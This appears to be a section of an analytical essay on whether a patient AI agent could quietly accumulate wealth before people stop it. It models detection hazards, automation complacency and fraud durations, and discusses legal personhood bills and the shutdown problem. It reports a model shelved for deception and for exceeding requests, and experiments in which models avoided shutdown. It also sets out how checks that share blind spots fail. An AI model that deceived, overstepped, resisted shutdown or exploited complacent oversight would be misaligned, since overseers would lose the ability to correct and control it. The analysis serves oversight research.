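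The figure also assumes that people stop each agent for separate reasons. Copies of one model share its flaws and its developer, and a new law would apply to all of them. An investigator who learns how one copy behaves can look for the same pattern in the others. If there is a 3% chance each year of a discovery that ends all of them, the chance that at least one copy lasts 30 years is at most 40%, however many there are. If every discovery exposes every copy, the chance is 4%, the same as for a single agent.

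Shared risk doesn't change the average number of surviving copies, but it makes them more likely to survive or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 96% chance that no copy lasts and a 4% chance that all 100 do, with $761 million between them. The people overseeing the copies can also make the same mistakes. If those overseeing one copy never think to ask about its savings, those overseeing the other 99 probably won't either.

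### Does the risk rise or fall with time?

A growing fortune attracts auditors, tax collectors, rivals and legislators. Authorities in England and Pennsylvania acted against private trusts because of how large they might become. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the agent's wealth, starting from h₀, the chance of growing M-fold becomes

e^(−(h₀/g)(M − 1))

If the hazard starts at 1% and rises as the agent grows, an agent growing at 7% has a 28% chance of growing tenfold and less than a one in a million chance of growing a hundredfold. If the hazard stayed at 1%, those chances would be 72% and 52%. Some people have more than $100 billion, so the risk can't keep rising this steeply forever, but those people have legal rights that no AI system has.

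A yearly tax of 2% of wealth reduces agents' average wealth as much as a 2% yearly chance of having everything seized. After 30 years, the tax leaves every agent with about 55% of what it would otherwise have had, while the risk of seizure leaves about 55% of agents with their full wealth and the rest with nothing. A government that mainly feared one very large owner would therefore do better with the tax.

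Years of reliable service would help a patient agent avoid scrutiny, because people tend to stop checking a machine that seems reliable. Psychologists call this tendency automation complacency. In flight-simulator experiments, people overseeing a consistently reliable automatic system missed more of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability.

Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of the effect. After n years without trouble, it puts the chance of trouble in the next year at 1/(n + 2). If people relax their scrutiny at the same pace, so that the agent's yearly chance of being stopped is also 1/(n + 2), that chance falls from 50% in the first year to about 3% in the thirtieth. The agent's chance of lasting t years is then

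1 / (t + 1)

or about 3% for 30 years. If scrutiny stayed at its first-year level, the chance would be about one in a billion.

### How long frauds last

Workplace fraud provides some data on how long people can gather money before anyone stops them. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the fraud examiners' association ACFE, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people cheated the organisations they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months. A summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, adds that a third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years.

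These figures imply a yearly hazard of about 56% in the first six months and about 44% between the first and fifth years. The risk falls somewhat with time but stays very high. A fraudster who faced a 44% risk every year would have about one chance in 30 million of lasting 30 years.

An AI agent that broke the law to get rich might do about as badly. One that stayed within the law would be much safer, because 43% of the frauds were discovered through tips, and few people would report a business for reinvesting its profits. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and suppliers, who presumably thought something was wrong. The data also leave out undiscovered frauds, so they overstate even a fraudster's risk of being caught.

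The few frauds that last for years cause the largest losses. Porte Brown gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Losses are also larger when the fraudster has worked for the organisation longer. The ACFE found a median loss of $50,000 for people in their first year and $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. Trust probably explains part of this difference. Rank also explains part of it, because people with long service are more likely to hold senior positions, and frauds by owners and executives cost more than nine times as much as those by ordinary employees.

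Organisations can raise the hazard rate. The median duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 months in the 2022 edition and has stayed there since. Surprise audits, management reviews and active monitoring of data were each associated with roughly 50% lower losses and detection times. Well-run organisations may be more likely to use these controls, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

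The hazard rate may fall partly because careless fraudsters get caught first, leaving a growing proportion of careful ones. This lowers the average risk even if no individual's risk changes. The same effect matters a great deal for AI agents. Suppose half of them face a 20% yearly chance of being stopped and the other half face 2%. If every agent faced the average risk of 11%, only 3% would last 30 years. In the mixed group, 27% would last, nearly all of them from the safer half.

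Repeated checks are less useful when they all tend to miss the same things. Thirty yearly reviews, each with an independent 10% chance of catching a dangerous agent, would catch it about 96% of the time. But if all 30 looked for the same warning signs and the agent never showed them, every review would miss it. Time helps people most if they use it to develop new kinds of checks.

### A model stopped before release

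People can stop a model most easily before anyone relies on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

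A single decision stopped every copy that customers would have run. No customer had built a business on the model or grown attached to it, as some had to GPT-4o. The decision also seems to have caused OpenAI fairly little delay. Seven weeks later, the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version.

The case suggests that an agent is most likely to be stopped at the very start, when it owns nothing and has no defenders. It is weaker evidence about the chance of stopping one in year ten or twenty. A short test can reveal deception and overstepping, but it might not reveal a tendency to save lawfully for decades, and testers would have no obvious reason to object to that tendency. An agent with a hostile plan, however, would have to deceive people for years, so a company that reliably refused to release deceptive models would stop many such plans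 before they began.

### What people can interrupt

After release, people can act against the agent or against what it has gathered.

| What people interrupt | Who could do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer or whoever runs its computers | Money, companies and contracts |
| Its computing licence | A supervising body, under metering like Aguirre's | The same assets |
| Its accounts | Banks, brokers and some issuers of digital tokens | Buildings, patents, staff and customers |
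| Its legal title | Courts or legislatures | Knowledge and people's loyalty |

Shutting down the model is the quickest of these measures, but it leaves the fortune for a successor. Taking away legal title is slow and likely to lead to a court case, but it is the only measure that undoes the accumulation. Freezing accounts may be the most useful first step. An agent that can't pay for computing, staff or lawyers can do very little, and officials are generally more willing to freeze money because they can release it if they turn out to be wrong.

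Several weak controls can add up. If each of the four had an independent 3% chance per year of stopping the agent, together they would have about an 11.5% chance per year of stopping it. The agent's expected wealth would then shrink even if it earned a 7% annual return.

All of these measures become harder to use as people come to depend on the agent, which is the situation Yampolskiy fears. Officials can freeze the accounts of an agent that trades shares with little harm to anyone else, but if the agent supplies a hospital with drugs, they need to find a replacement supplier first. A longer wait therefore gives people more evidence about the agent but makes it harder to act on that evidence. Slowness helps them most if they use the early years to keep alternatives to the agent available.

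### Who owns an AI's money?

In the United States, an AI system can't own anything in its own name. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that current law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons, which are entities with their own rights and duties. An agent can therefore control property only through people or through companies, which are legal persons.

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. The early laws were only partly about AI. Idaho's also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's to weather and plants, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*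 (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported. That bill would not change the legal status of existing corporations, according to BillTrack50.

House Bill 469 in the Ohio General Assembly would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. A clause quoted in *ohio house bill 469*, a commentary on the bill, would bar them from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

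Such a rule would give courts someone to tax, sue or order to stop. The owner could also dismiss the agent at any time without a trial. A fortune owned by a person would face the dangers that have broken up most human fortunes, so the agent's patience would matter much less than its owner's. But an owner who was getting rich from the agent would have a strong reason to keep it running and defend it against regulators.

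A company avoids some of these problems because it doesn't die. AI Frontiers points out that the laws passed so far don't settle whether something that isn't a legal person can run a corporation. The Ohio bill and a similar one in the Missouri Senate would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, but wouldn't limit how much the people in those positions rely on an AI's advice.

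Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, cited by AI Frontiers, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts would make them easier to hold accountable. An agent with assets has something to lose, so a court could fine it or cut off its access to computing. Secure property would also make lawful saving safer for the agent and give it less reason to try to seize control early, as Saklakov's model implies. But the same security would lower the agent's hazard rate and let its fortune grow for longer. AI Frontiers acknowledges that legal rights might help rogue agents accumulate wealth or political power.

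As an alternative to a complete ban on personhood, AI Frontiers suggests narrower rules, such as barring AI systems from bank accounts or the stock market. Of all these proposals, such a bar would limit patient accumulation the most, because it would leave an agent with only its income from work, which a speed limit reduces more than other income.

### What a patient agent would pay to keep running

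People's chances of stopping an agent also depend on whether the agent tries to prevent it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considered how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to influence whether it is pressed, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proved three theorems about why such agents are hard to design, the third of which concerns patience.

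Thornley describes an agent's life as a list of numbers that show how far it achieves its goal in each period. For an agent that wants to discover facts, (6, 2, shutdown) means six facts in the first period, two in the second and then shutdown. To be of much use, such an agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts in the next period. It should therefore prefer

(0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown)

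Thornley also assumes that a last period in which the agent discovers nothing makes no difference to it. That makes (50, 0, shutdown) exactly as good as (50, shutdown), so the agent must prefer

(0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown)

In other words, it would give up 50 facts in the first period to avoid being shut down in the second.

A more patient agent would give up more facts to avoid shutdown. With a discount factor of d, it would give up as many as 101d facts, which is about 51 when d is 0.5 and 91 when d is 0.9. The difference is far larger when the agent has a long future ahead of it. If it expected 101 facts in every later period, avoiding shutdown would be worth 101 facts when d is 0.5, 909 when d is 0.9 and about 10,000 when d is 0.99.

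The general theorem applies to agents that meet four conditions. The agent's preference between two options must not depend on what else is available. It must care only about the numbers in the list and when shutdown comes. Its preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. They must also be complete, so that given any two options, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. An agent that meets these conditions and is patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss to prevent its shutdown or, if it prefers to be shut down, to cause it.

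A speed limit changes none of these conditions, and an agent that has accumulated resources for years has more to use for interfering with shutdown. But the theorem concerns only how much an agent is willing to give up in order to interfere. For Thornley, the question is whether people can ensure that interfering would require the agent to give up more than that. He considers impatient agents a promising solution but notes that they would be less useful. They would also have little reason to save for decades, so training agents to be impatient would weaken both parts of the argument for patient accumulation.

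Another solution is to drop completeness. Thornley, Carissa Cullen and others trained simple agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Such an agent does its best with whatever time it has and won't give up anything to get more. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this makes agents much less useful. He describes a game in which an agent has two moves to collect coins and can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects every coin. An agent trained to have no preference about length presses it only about half the time, however many coins it misses.

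This drawback is greatest when the agent decides how long to keep working. For an agent that manages a pension fund, the client and the law already make that decision, so the drawback might be small. The method is therefore attractive for the kind of patient agent this argument is about.

### Would the agent stop when asked?

Thorstad raised a more basic objection in a June 2026 paper. He argues that Thornley's first theorem, according to which agents that prefer to keep running will try to prevent their shutdown, describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He does not discuss Thornley's third theorem.

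An urgent request to stop can change an agent's decision because the people asking may know of a danger it has missed. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see defying the request as bad in itself. Thorstad concludes that an agent would resist to the point of catastrophe only if it badly misunderstood what people want or largely didn't care. He thinks Thornley's results give no reason to expect either.

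The reply also works against the third theorem, but less well the more patient the agent is. If the agent in the example disliked disobeying as much as losing 200 facts, it would accept shutdown when d is 0.5, because it would gain only 101 facts by resisting. When d is 0.9, it would gain 909 facts and would resist. To accept shutdown, a patient agent therefore needs a much stronger reluctance to disobey than an impatient one, or must refuse to disobey however much it would gain. Thornley doubts that anyone can yet check how strong or general a trained reluctance is.

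Experiments so far give limited support to fears that AI agents will resist shutdown. In one that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

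Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down, so much of the original behaviour was probably confusion about conflicting instructions. However, all of these models date from 2025, and shutting down only meant leaving a list of problems unfinished, while an agent with decades of savings would have far more to lose.

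Thorstad's point about evidence is most convincing in an emergency, when people can explain what has gone wrong. They would have to stop a patient agent long before then. After ten years of growth at 7% a year, an agent that started with $1 million would have about $2 million and perhaps a spotless record. It would learn little about any danger from a request to shut down, because nobody could yet point to one. The agent might conclude that people were being overcautious, and its owner and customers might well agree. If people waited until the danger was obvious, they could give better reasons for the request, but the agent would have more money to spend on resisting it.
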